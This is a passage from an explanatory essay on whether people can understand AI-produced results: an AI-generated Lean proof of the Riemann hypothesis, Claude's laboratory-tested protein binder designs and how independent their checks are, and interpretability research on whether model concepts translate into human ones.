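These numbers fit a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, relayed by Torres, that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But Zador admits that the map is rough, because he produced it automatically and sorted two of the five proofs more crudely than the others. Some of the breadth may also come from tools that Claude had to build because Lean's library lacked them. A human author would have cited a textbook for many of these.

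The map also can't show whether the proof contains a new kind of mathematics. Every file had to go into one of 35 existing fields, so a file full of new ideas would have been assigned to whichever field had the most similar vocabulary. The probes that found human concepts in AlphaZero had much the same limitation.

Some mathematicians hope that the proof contains new ideas. Torres notes that the number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed what such ideas could make possible in their subject. The chain of theta lifts is the obvious candidate. Each lift is an established operation, but using a thousand of them in place of repeated zeros appears to be new. If that idea remains after the proof is rewritten and also works elsewhere, it will look like a new framing that people can learn, as the colouring of the chessboard was. In that case, the second half of Tao's March prediction,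 about a new connection, may have been right after all.

Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more positions than a person could. The comparison seems to go too far. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, whose report Torres summarises, describes an expert guiding Claude through months of repeated work. He contrasts this with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the line of attack, and Claude got ahead of him on material he did not know well.

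On present evidence, the main obstacles to reading this proof are its length and breadth. Every concept in it must have an exact definition that leads back to ones already in Lean's library, or the code would not compile. A finished formal proof therefore can't rest on a distinction that nobody is able to state, so the most extreme kind of distance from human concepts does not seem to be the problem here. But an exact definition may still mean nothing to the person reading it, and it doesn't show what concepts Claude used internally while looking for the proof.

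### AI results that people did understand

On the day that Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and two other mathematicians also released two AI-assisted results about fluids. Both concern blowup, in which the equations of fluid motion predict that a smoothly moving fluid will develop a singularity, such as an infinite speed, in a finite time. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the three results by how "digested" they were.

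| Result | What people could read on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blowup in the Euler equations, for fluids without internal friction | A human-readable proof |
| Blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations, for fluids with internal friction | A paper with a clear general strategy, which still needed proper writing |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

Alpöge worked on all three with heavy help from AI, so neither his attitude to explanation nor the use of AI can account for the difference. The state of the subject seems to matter more. The Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the routes that experts already expected to work. It uses a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies close to it. Someone who knows the field can follow that outline before reading the details.

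An earlier result about fluids shows that a useful explanation can be short. In September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved blowup for the Euler equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) reports that Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. The method builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it takes over, just in time for the next. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already developed this approach, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks reworking the AI's contribution into an acceptable form.

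AI has also proved results in number theory. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof that experts had managed to understand. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Under it, all the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie, while the full hypothesis puts them on a line. One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

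Experts did much of the work of explaining the fluid results before publishing them. Alpöge released the Riemann proof before anyone had done that work, and the material would take several specialists to cover. An overseer who wants a readable argument may therefore do better to ask for one before accepting the result than to try to extract one afterwards.

### Does an unreadable proof count as a proof?

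Philosophers debated a similar question in the 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements and checked them by computer, which was more work than any person could repeat by hand. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can look it over and take it in. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof, so mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on evidence that the machine had worked properly, as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing what counts as a proof.

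Still, people understood the four-colour proof fairly well. They knew why the list of arrangements was sufficient and what the computer was checking, and lacked only the thousands of routine details. For the Riemann proof, nobody can yet survey even the justification for the main idea, so Tymoczko's worry applies more strongly.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use. Mathematicians used to produce both together because they had to understand the main ideas before they could write out a long and complicated logical proof. AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede compare such a proof to "42", which the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer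 to life, the universe and everything.

De Toffoli and Duede wrote that essay about an OpenAI result on Navier–Stokes. They accept that a Lean proof provides certainty, but object that a real solution needs both kinds of proof. In a later article on the Riemann hypothesis, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they add that a proof has traditionally let each reader believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, because the reader can, in principle, check the proof alone. Someone who accepts a 17-million-line proof because it passed a computer check is trusting the software and the people who ran it.

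The mathematician William Thurston had given the best-known account of what else proofs are for. In 1994 he wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics, and that they are not trying to meet a quota of theorems. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, quotes Thurston and breaks the work of solving a problem into five stages:

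1. Someone generates a proof.
2. Someone verifies that it is correct.
3. Someone explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand.
4. The community digests and accepts it.
5. The result enters the standard theory of the field, often with a better proof than the first one.

Tao expects AI to speed up the first two stages much more than the last two, so that correct proofs will accumulate faster than people can absorb them. In an essay dated August 2026, he warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Such a proof appeared three months later. Tao's rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

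Tao thinks better writing by AI would not necessarily solve the problem. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of which parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. An AI can remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) makes a related complaint about OpenAI, which spread 372 results over 719 documents in October. Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to say which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. For an overseer with limited time, that information is more useful than smooth prose, because misunderstandings are most likely in the new steps.

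Tao also fears that an answer that mathematicians have not yet understood can do harm. A few days before OpenAI announced its result, Tao (2026) wrote that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. People invent techniques while trying to solve hard problems. If the answer arrives first, fewer people may try, and the techniques may never appear. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes changing incentives by giving compelling explanations of why a proof works the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned.

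A good reply to the stronger versions of this case is that a theorem that has passed a reliable check is true, and people can use it without understanding why it holds. On the day the check succeeded, all the published results that had assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer needed to assume it. Volunteers soon combined the new proof with existing Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers, and nobody had to understand the theta lifts. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge that mathematicians in practice trust one another for tools from outside their own areas.

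A readable argument isn't necessarily more reliable, either. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already spent months on it. Torres notes that within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems to Vakil. De Toffoli and Duede give an older example. Thurston's proof of a major theorem in geometry conveyed a great insight, but two critics complained that its incompleteness could hinder others.

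The reply seems right about knowledge. It would be odd to say that nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true when the evidence for it is better than for many published theorems. Much of the remaining disagreement is over the word "proof". Tao, De Toffoli and Duede don't deny the theorem. Aaronson considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available, but he doesn't expect 17 million lines of code to satisfy mathematicians. They all agree that the result is right and that each step of the argument is valid, which are the things an overseer checks. They also agree that people do not yet understand how the steps together prove the result.

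### What understanding would give an overseer

The mutilated chessboard is a simple example of what is missing from a proof nobody can read. A program that rules out every arrangement of dominoes on one board proves something about that board only. The colouring argument covers every board, of any size, that is missing two squares of the same colour. Readers can also see the argument's limits. If the missing squares have opposite colours, equal numbers of each colour remain and the argument proves nothing. Dominoes can then always cover the rest of an ordinary 8×8 board.

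The Riemann proof covers the zeta function and a family of close relatives, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, but mathematicians expect the same pattern in much broader families. Nobody can yet say whether the proof's method works for those. A person who understood its chain of theta lifts might see the answer quickly. Without that understanding, the only option is to ask an AI to try extending the proof. A computer could check the new proof if the AI succeeded, but if it failed, nobody would know whether the method breaks down in the broader families or the AI had just not found a way to extend it.

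Understanding why a method works matters more when people use it where no theorem applies. Nobody could have predicted from KataGo's record at Go that rings of stones would defeat it. A proved theorem has no hidden exceptions of that kind within its stated conditions, but those conditions rarely match a practical problem exactly. An engineer can judge whether a small mismatch matters if they know why the result holds. Otherwise, they have to test or guess.

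Understanding a proof also helps people notice that they have asked the wrong question. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 shows that a fluid can reach infinite speed when an outside force pushes it. It left open whether this can happen without such a force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster answered that stronger question in November. Before either result, Tao had pointed out that solving the problem either way would do little for practical work such as weather forecasting, where people already know well how far to trust their calculations. He valued the problem mainly for the mathematics that solving it might produce. A computer check cannot detect that a question was the wrong one to ask, because it only compares the proof with the question someone wrote down.

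## Can people trust protein designs whose reasons they do not know?

People who design proteins with AI usually don't know why a program produced one arrangement of amino acids rather than another. They rely on laboratory tests, because nobody can formally specify a safe medicine the way a mathematician can state exactly what a proof has to establish. Many of the proposed proteins fail, but those that pass can still be useful.

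### How a program designs a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Their order is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as digest food or stick to a virus. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences (*An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold*), or about 10¹³⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these sequences would not fold into anything useful.

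Structure prediction works out a protein's shape from its sequence. The best-known program for this is AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind. Protein design instead starts with a job and looks for a sequence that will do it. The most common job is to stick to a chosen target protein. Proteins that do this are called *binders*, and many medicines are binders.

*De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) introduced RFdiffusion, a diffusion model. Its developers added random noise to the structures of known proteins and trained a network to remove it. To design a protein that binds a target, the network starts from pure noise beside the target and removes a little at a time until it has a plausible backbone, the path of the protein chain through space. A second network then picks amino acids that should fold into that backbone.

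BindCraft starts from a random sequence. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, AlphaFold2 predicts how this sequence would sit against the target and estimates how reliable that prediction is. BindCraft then works backwards through AlphaFold2's network to find changes to the sequence that would raise that estimate, and repeats the process many times.

Protein language models learn from sequences alone. They are given natural sequences with some amino acids hidden and learn to fill them in. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, trained its model ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences (Biohub, 2026). Such a model can also fill in a sequence that is mostly blank, which produces a new protein.

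All these methods output a sequence and some scores. None of them gives a reason for putting a particular amino acid at position 40.

### One design from target to laboratory

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Claude designed binders for 16 target proteins, including RBX1, which is part of the machinery that human cells use to mark other proteins for destruction. In one set-up, Claude had 24 hours and $10,000 of computing for each target. It was given 16,000 words of instructions on how experts run such a project, but had to decide for itself where on RBX1 to bind and what shape to use.

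Claude read about the target, picked a surface on it, and ran several open-source programs to generate backbones. Other networks chose the sequences. Claude discarded candidates that closely resembled known proteins, scored the rest with three structure predictors, and delivered 30 designs ranked from most to least promising.

Adaptyv, a Swiss testing company, converted each sequence into DNA and made the protein in a mixture of ribosomes and other cell parts, with no living cells. It fixed the protein to a sensor, washed RBX1 over it at five concentrations, and measured how much stuck. The result is a number called *K*_D, the concentration at which half of the binder molecules are occupied:

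fraction occupied = [target] / ([target] + *K*_D)

A lower *K*_D means tighter binding. Claude's first-ranked design had a *K*_D of 3.9 nanomolar (nM), compared with 45 nM for the winner of an earlier open competition, which Adaptyv measured on the same plate. At a concentration of 10 nM, RBX1 would occupy about 72% of Claude's design and 18% of the competition winner. Another laboratory made Claude's design in human cells and measured a *K*_D of 8.4 nM against RBX1 joined to one of its natural partners. The design did not bind to an unrelated protein.

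Claude recorded its decisions, so a person can read why it chose a particular surface or program. The record can't explain the choice of each amino acid, because those choices came from networks that don't output reasons. The resulting design is still well tested.

### How often designs work

Older physics-based methods had success rates generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* reports that one project during the transition to AI tested about 80,000 designs against four targets. Recent projects test tens of designs per target.

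Shanehsazzadeh reports results for 15 targets, after excluding one that clumped during testing. *ProteoCraft* (2026) describes binders for PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system, and for IFNAR2, a receptor for an immune signal. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, used the language model ESM3 to design fluorescent proteins. Successful designs are easy to identify because they glow.

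| Work | What the protein had to do | Designs tested | Number that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanehsazzadeh | Bind one of 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 (27%) |
| *ProteoCraft* | Bind PD-L1 | 35 | 29 (83%) |
| *ProteoCraft* | Bind IFNAR2 | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| Hayes and colleagues, first round | Glow | 88 | about 17 (19%) |

These percentages are hard to compare because hit rates depend so much on the target. Claude's designs bound one target, TREM2, in 72 of 90 cases and another, the bacterial protein MBP, in none of 90. On two of the six targets, the difference between Claude's hit rate and that of the past competition could easily be chance (for one, it is 1 binder in 30 against 1 in 106), so Adaptyv overstates the result when it writes that Claude beat the hit rates of all its past competitions. Claude also had the published results of four competitions, including the one on RBX1, in its reading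 material.

Many of the successful proteins are unlike anything in nature. Shanehsazzadeh searched the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, for relatives of Claude's designs. For 98% of the designs, no known chain shared 30% or more of its amino acids. By comparison, the human and mouse versions of PD-L1 are 73% identical. *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure* reports that ESM3's first round produced a protein that shared 57% of its sequence with a known fluorescent protein and was about 50 times dimmer than natural ones. A second round started from that protein and led to a bright one that is 58% identical to its nearest known relative.

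An unfamiliar sequence can still have a familiar shape. About 90% of Claude's designs consist of helices packed together, the easiest kind of protein to design. The other designs bound their targets less than half as often (13% versus 28%), although they were not spread evenly across targets and methods.

### Which checks are independent?

Designers usually judge a candidate first by a structure predictor's confidence in its own prediction. They may then use a different predictor to check whether the sequence will fold and bind as intended. *CODesign* (2026) counts a design as successful if AlphaFold2 is highly confident about it and predicts a shape within 1.5 ångströms of the intended one, about the width of an atom. This test compares the outputs of two programs, so a design can pass without anyone making the protein. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design*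 (2026) announces a new model, RFD4-Proteina, with success rates five to ten times higher than before. That increase was measured on computational benchmarks, though the team also tested designs in the lab.

Two programs trained on the same archive can agree and both be wrong. The risk is greatest when one program helped make the design it evaluates. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* describes a workflow in which BindCraft uses AlphaFold2 to improve each sequence and then ranks the results by AlphaFold2's confidence. A search like this may find a sequence that binds, or one that AlphaFold2 scores wrongly, much as the search against KataGo found positions that KataGo evaluated wrongly. AlphaFold2 provides a more independent check on RFdiffusion designs, but both programs were trained on the Protein Data Bank.

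The laboratories tested every design Claude delivered, including the weaker ones, so the results give some idea of how well the scores work. The combined score of the three predictors was useful for ranking designs for the same target. It got 0.52, where random ordering would average 0.31 and a perfect ranking would get 1. Seven predictors not used in the original ranking got 0.57 together, so checking designs with other predictors seems to help a little, even when their training is similar.

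The scores were much worse at predicting that a whole project would fail. The three least successful targets had median scores between 0.68 and 0.70, while VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound, scored 0.72. The scores alone gave little reason to expect 54 binders for one target and none for another.

A laboratory sensor is the first check that shares no training data with the designer. The two laboratories didn't know which model had made a design or how Claude had ranked it, and they used different methods. They agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Some disagreements came from measurement errors. One design appeared to bind a protein from the Nipah virus, but the same signal appeared with an unrelated protein, so it was an artefact. Such errors come from the physics of the sensor, and there is no reason to expect them to coincide with a structure predictor's errors.

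Binding doesn't show that a protein has the intended shape or grips the target in the intended place. Researchers can check this by measuring the structure with X-rays or an electron microscope. Nobody has done this for Claude's designs, so every picture of one is a prediction. There are good precedents among other proteins. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* (Bennett, Watson and colleagues, 2025) reports designed antibodies that match their models in atomic detail, but this doesn't show that Claude's designs match theirs.

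People who use these tools don't really trust a design until they have measured whether it binds. Half of Claude's first-ranked designs failed to bind. People can rely on the measurement because a design that fails on a sensor harms nobody and costs little.

### What a binding test leaves out

In Adaptyv's test, the target flowed over each design for five minutes at each concentration, but a medicine may stay in someone's body for weeks, among thousands of other proteins. It might bind to the wrong one, clump together, or slowly damage an organ. The immune system might also attack it, especially if it is a protein that no body has encountered before. Adaptyv acknowledges that its tested binders are not medicines, and lists manufacturing, effects in living cells, and safety in animals and people among the remaining steps. 快科技's *Claude成功设计出蛋白质 人类距离“攻克大部分疾病” 还有多远？* (2026), a Chinese news report,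 notes that no protein drug designed from scratch by AI had yet reached the market.

Biohub also tested what its PD-L1 binders do once they bind. In the laboratory, they restored signalling in immune cells by blocking the same pathway as existing cancer drugs. This is evidence that the binders do something useful, but not that they are safe.

Doctors have often accepted treatments before anyone could explain how they worked. Companies sold aspirin from 1899, but John Vane only showed in 1971 that it stops the body making prostaglandins, which promote pain and inflammation. Prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, so his finding explained the stomach damage that doctors already knew aspirin could cause, and gave them reason to expect it from other drugs that work the same way.

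Knowing how a drug works is useful because trials miss rare harms, and doctors can use the mechanism to work out what to look for. If a drug seriously injures one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including even one such injury.

People can often predict some effects of a designed binder from what they know about its target, even if they don't know why the binder has the amino acids it has. For example, TNFα is a protein that drives inflammation and helps the body fight infection, so any drug that blocks it is likely to raise the risk of infection. But knowing about TNFα doesn't help people predict what else the binder might stick to.

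Nearly all of Claude's TREM2 binders (68 of 69) also bound the mouse version of TREM2, but only 2 of 36 PD-L1 binders bound mouse PD-L1. A binder that does not bind the mouse protein could appear harmless in mice only because it does nothing there. Shanehsazzadeh counted how many amino acids in each predicted contact area differ between the species, but the counts could not have predicted which binders would bind the mouse protein. Binders with no differences in the contact area bound it 36% of the time, and those with five or more did so 52% of the time. Some predicted structures may be wrong, or counting differences may be too crude, but it is hard to tell without measured structures.

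### What protein models have learned

Researchers have also looked inside protein language models for the knowledge behind their outputs. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a sum of many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

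Here **x** is the layer's activity at one amino acid, **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied this method to a small model, ESM-2, expanding each layer's 320 neurons into 10,420 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts record what the parts of proteins do. Up to 2,548 features in a layer closely matched a known concept, such as a binding site, compared with at most 46 neurons. When they scrambled the model's weights, no features matched these biological concepts, so the matches reflect what the model learned.

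A protein model's concepts are sometimes finer than those in textbooks. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found separate features for the start of a helix, for a helix buried inside a protein, and for helices of a certain length, but no single feature for a helix. Biologists can understand these distinctions once someone points them out.

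Swiss-Prot's concepts label fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found. Some of the others probably represent known biology that the database doesn't record. For example, one unlabelled group responds to glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes that attach sugars. Others may be by-products of the autoencoder, and some may represent real biology that nobody has noticed. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features that point to amino acids nobody had linked to heat resistance. Like the network's hint about knots, these are leads that an experiment would have to justify.

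According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), AI agents have written a biological description of all 16,384 features for Biohub's larger model. Such descriptions can be wrong or too broad. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, had linked one of its features to viral DNA hidden in bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* tested that feature and found that it picked out the viral DNA cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to the wrong places.

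Even accurate descriptions of what a model represents would explain little about why a design works. A biologist could learn from them that the model represents buried helices, but not why a particular helix will bind to RBX1.

### Checks that depend on familiarity

Biologists often work out what a natural protein does by finding its relatives, since related proteins tend to have similar functions. That method is of little help with the 98% of Claude's designs that have no close match in the archive. Safety screening that looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences can also miss redesigned versions of them. Developers improved the screening after researchers discovered this.

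Checks that compare a design with known proteins are the first to weaken as designs become less like natural proteins, because they need similar proteins for the comparison. A sensor works equally well on a natural protein and on one that has never existed before.

Confidence scores probably fall somewhere in between, depending on what the models have learned. Biohub believes that its model has learned the physical rules of proteins from the record of evolution. If so, its scores should carry over to new proteins. Adams and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that protein language models mainly store common patterns of amino acids and which parts of a protein touch. Binders with unfamiliar sequences are some evidence for Biohub's view, but a model could also produce them by combining familiar patterns in new ways.

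One of Shanehsazzadeh's targets, BBF-14, is itself a designed protein, so it has no evolutionary history for a model to learn from. Only 3 of 90 designs bound it, all weakly, and Claude had ranked them 20th, 21st and 27th in their lists of 30. But Claude did even worse on MBP, a natural and well-studied protein, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason designs fail.

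## Can a machine's concepts be translated into human ones?

Biologists have names for only some of the features inside protein models. Writers on AI safety have long disagreed about how much of an AI's thinking can be put into human terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, expects its thinking to be hard to translate. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects different minds that learn about the same world to form many of the same concepts.

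### Why the concepts might not match

In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky wrote that a language model very likely contains "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking". The argument is that training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, regardless of how the network produces them, and many internal mechanisms could produce equally good outputs. Human concepts grew out of one kind of brain, with its own senses, needs and evolutionary history, and a network shares none of these. So training will probably find a mechanism different from the human one.

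Yudkowsky argues that learning from human writing may not give a machine human concepts, because predicting what people write is different from thinking as they do. For example, a nurse can predict what a feverish patient will say without having a fever.

An AI's concepts may also move further from ours as it becomes more capable. If better predictions require better concepts, as they have in physics, a more capable AI has more reason to replace human concepts with its own. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares such an AI to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and has to explain how they work.

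Even if many mechanisms would work, it doesn't clearly follow that training will find a strange one, because training doesn't pick mechanisms at random. If the world makes a few concepts far more useful than the alternatives, very different learners may all end up with them.

### Why they might match

Wentworth calls this possibility the natural abstraction hypothesis, and often illustrates it with a gas. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. Someone across the room can't track them all and would gain little by trying, because collisions scramble the details almost at once. Only a few quantities, such as temperature and volume, still matter at a distance, so any observer with limited memory does best to track those. Wentworth proposes that most of the world is like this, that everyday human concepts are largely such summaries, and that many other kinds of mind would learn roughly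 the same ones.

Wentworth and David Lorell later gave an exact condition. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world, for example two long series of tosses of the same bent coin. A summary Λ is *natural* if it meets two requirements:

- *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known.
- Λ can be worked out from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The coin's bias very nearly meets both conditions. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about one series from the other, and either series is enough to estimate the bias.

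Suppose two minds use different natural summaries, Λ and Λ′. Since Λ′ can be worked out from either series, it is information that the two series share. But once Λ is known, the series share no further information, so Λ must determine Λ′. The same reasoning with the roles swapped shows that Λ′ determines Λ. Each mind's summary therefore translates completely into the other's.

This guarantee holds only if both minds agree on the probabilities and on how the world divides into parts. It also covers only concepts of things that leave the same evidence in many places, as a dog does in its shape, bark and footprints. It is much less clear whether "consent" or "a fair price" works that way. And the hypothesis doesn't imply that people already have all the natural concepts. An AI could have some that people lack, just as people with thermometers had a concept of temperature that people with only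 "hot" and "cold" lacked, though people should be able to learn them.

### Do separately trained models agree?

If Wentworth is right, models trained in different ways should come to represent things similarly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that they do, and that they are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality.

A model turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each model's space. The score is the average share of neighbours that two models have in common:

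score = average over items *i* of |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

Here *N*_A(*i*) is the set of neighbours that model A gives to item *i*. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to give items neighbours that more closely matched those from the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were also more alike.

Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why different models' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions. They also reproduced an earlier finding that, in models trained only on text, the distances between colours closely match how different those colours look to people. This finding bears more directly on translation.

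The highest score between language and vision models, however, was 0.16 out of 1. If each list has ten neighbours drawn from a thousand items, chance would give about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance. At that score, the two models still disagree about more than eight of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) question these measurements because some scores rise with a model's size even when the two representations are unrelated. In measures that compare all the distances at once, the score for unrelated representations grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more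 chances to match by luck.

Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer matched, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

Convergence in overall structure remains an open question because the correction for picking the best layers can itself remove the trend, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle*. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", yet finds no consensus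 on what models are converging towards.

Even undisputed agreement between machines and people about which things are similar would be only a start for a translator. Two people may agree that wolves resemble dogs and still draw the line between them in different places, and an overseer's hardest cases usually lie near such lines. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects that matching patterns don't show what a representation does in the system as a whole. For example, AlphaZero's network contained a measure of imbalance but barely used it.

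These models also learned from photographs people took and sentences people wrote, so their agreement may come from the human data rather than from the world itself. AlphaZero is a better test because it never saw a human game. Researchers found human concepts in it, which supports Wentworth's view, though they could not explain everything they found. Huh and colleagues also expect convergence only in systems that perform many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

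### What a single neuron does

Researchers can test Yudkowsky's claim more directly by examining a model's internals. A neuron is a small unit of a network that outputs one number, and for years researchers could make no sense of most neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. A famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers built sparse autoencoders, like those used on protein models, to separate these concepts.

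In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped establish this view, attacked it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many strange mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls all this a working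 hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

A follow-up by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well short descriptions of neurons predict what they do. Given only the description, another AI could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text, and a neuron for Colorado will seldom fire on a random passage. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its output with one predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible repair could have fixed. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

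*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. It describes a neuron that responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which explains why it responds to such different questions. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. An earlier study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that researchers can trace a model's computations through about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

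*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Still, several teams using different methods have found that most neurons they examined do something a person can describe. This is considerable evidence against the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's claim, at least for models trained on human text.

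### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

People can understand each of a model's concepts and still not understand its reasoning. Suppose researchers find neurons for "the user is a child", "the question is about medicine" and "state a dose". Even if all three labels are right, researchers can't tell from them whether the model will reduce the dose for the child. That depends on how the neurons act on one another, and Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question.

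There are also a great many neurons to combine. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or part of one) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. As with the 65-million-clause chessboard proof, a person would have too much to read. Reading 286,000 labels at one a second would take more than three days for a single token.

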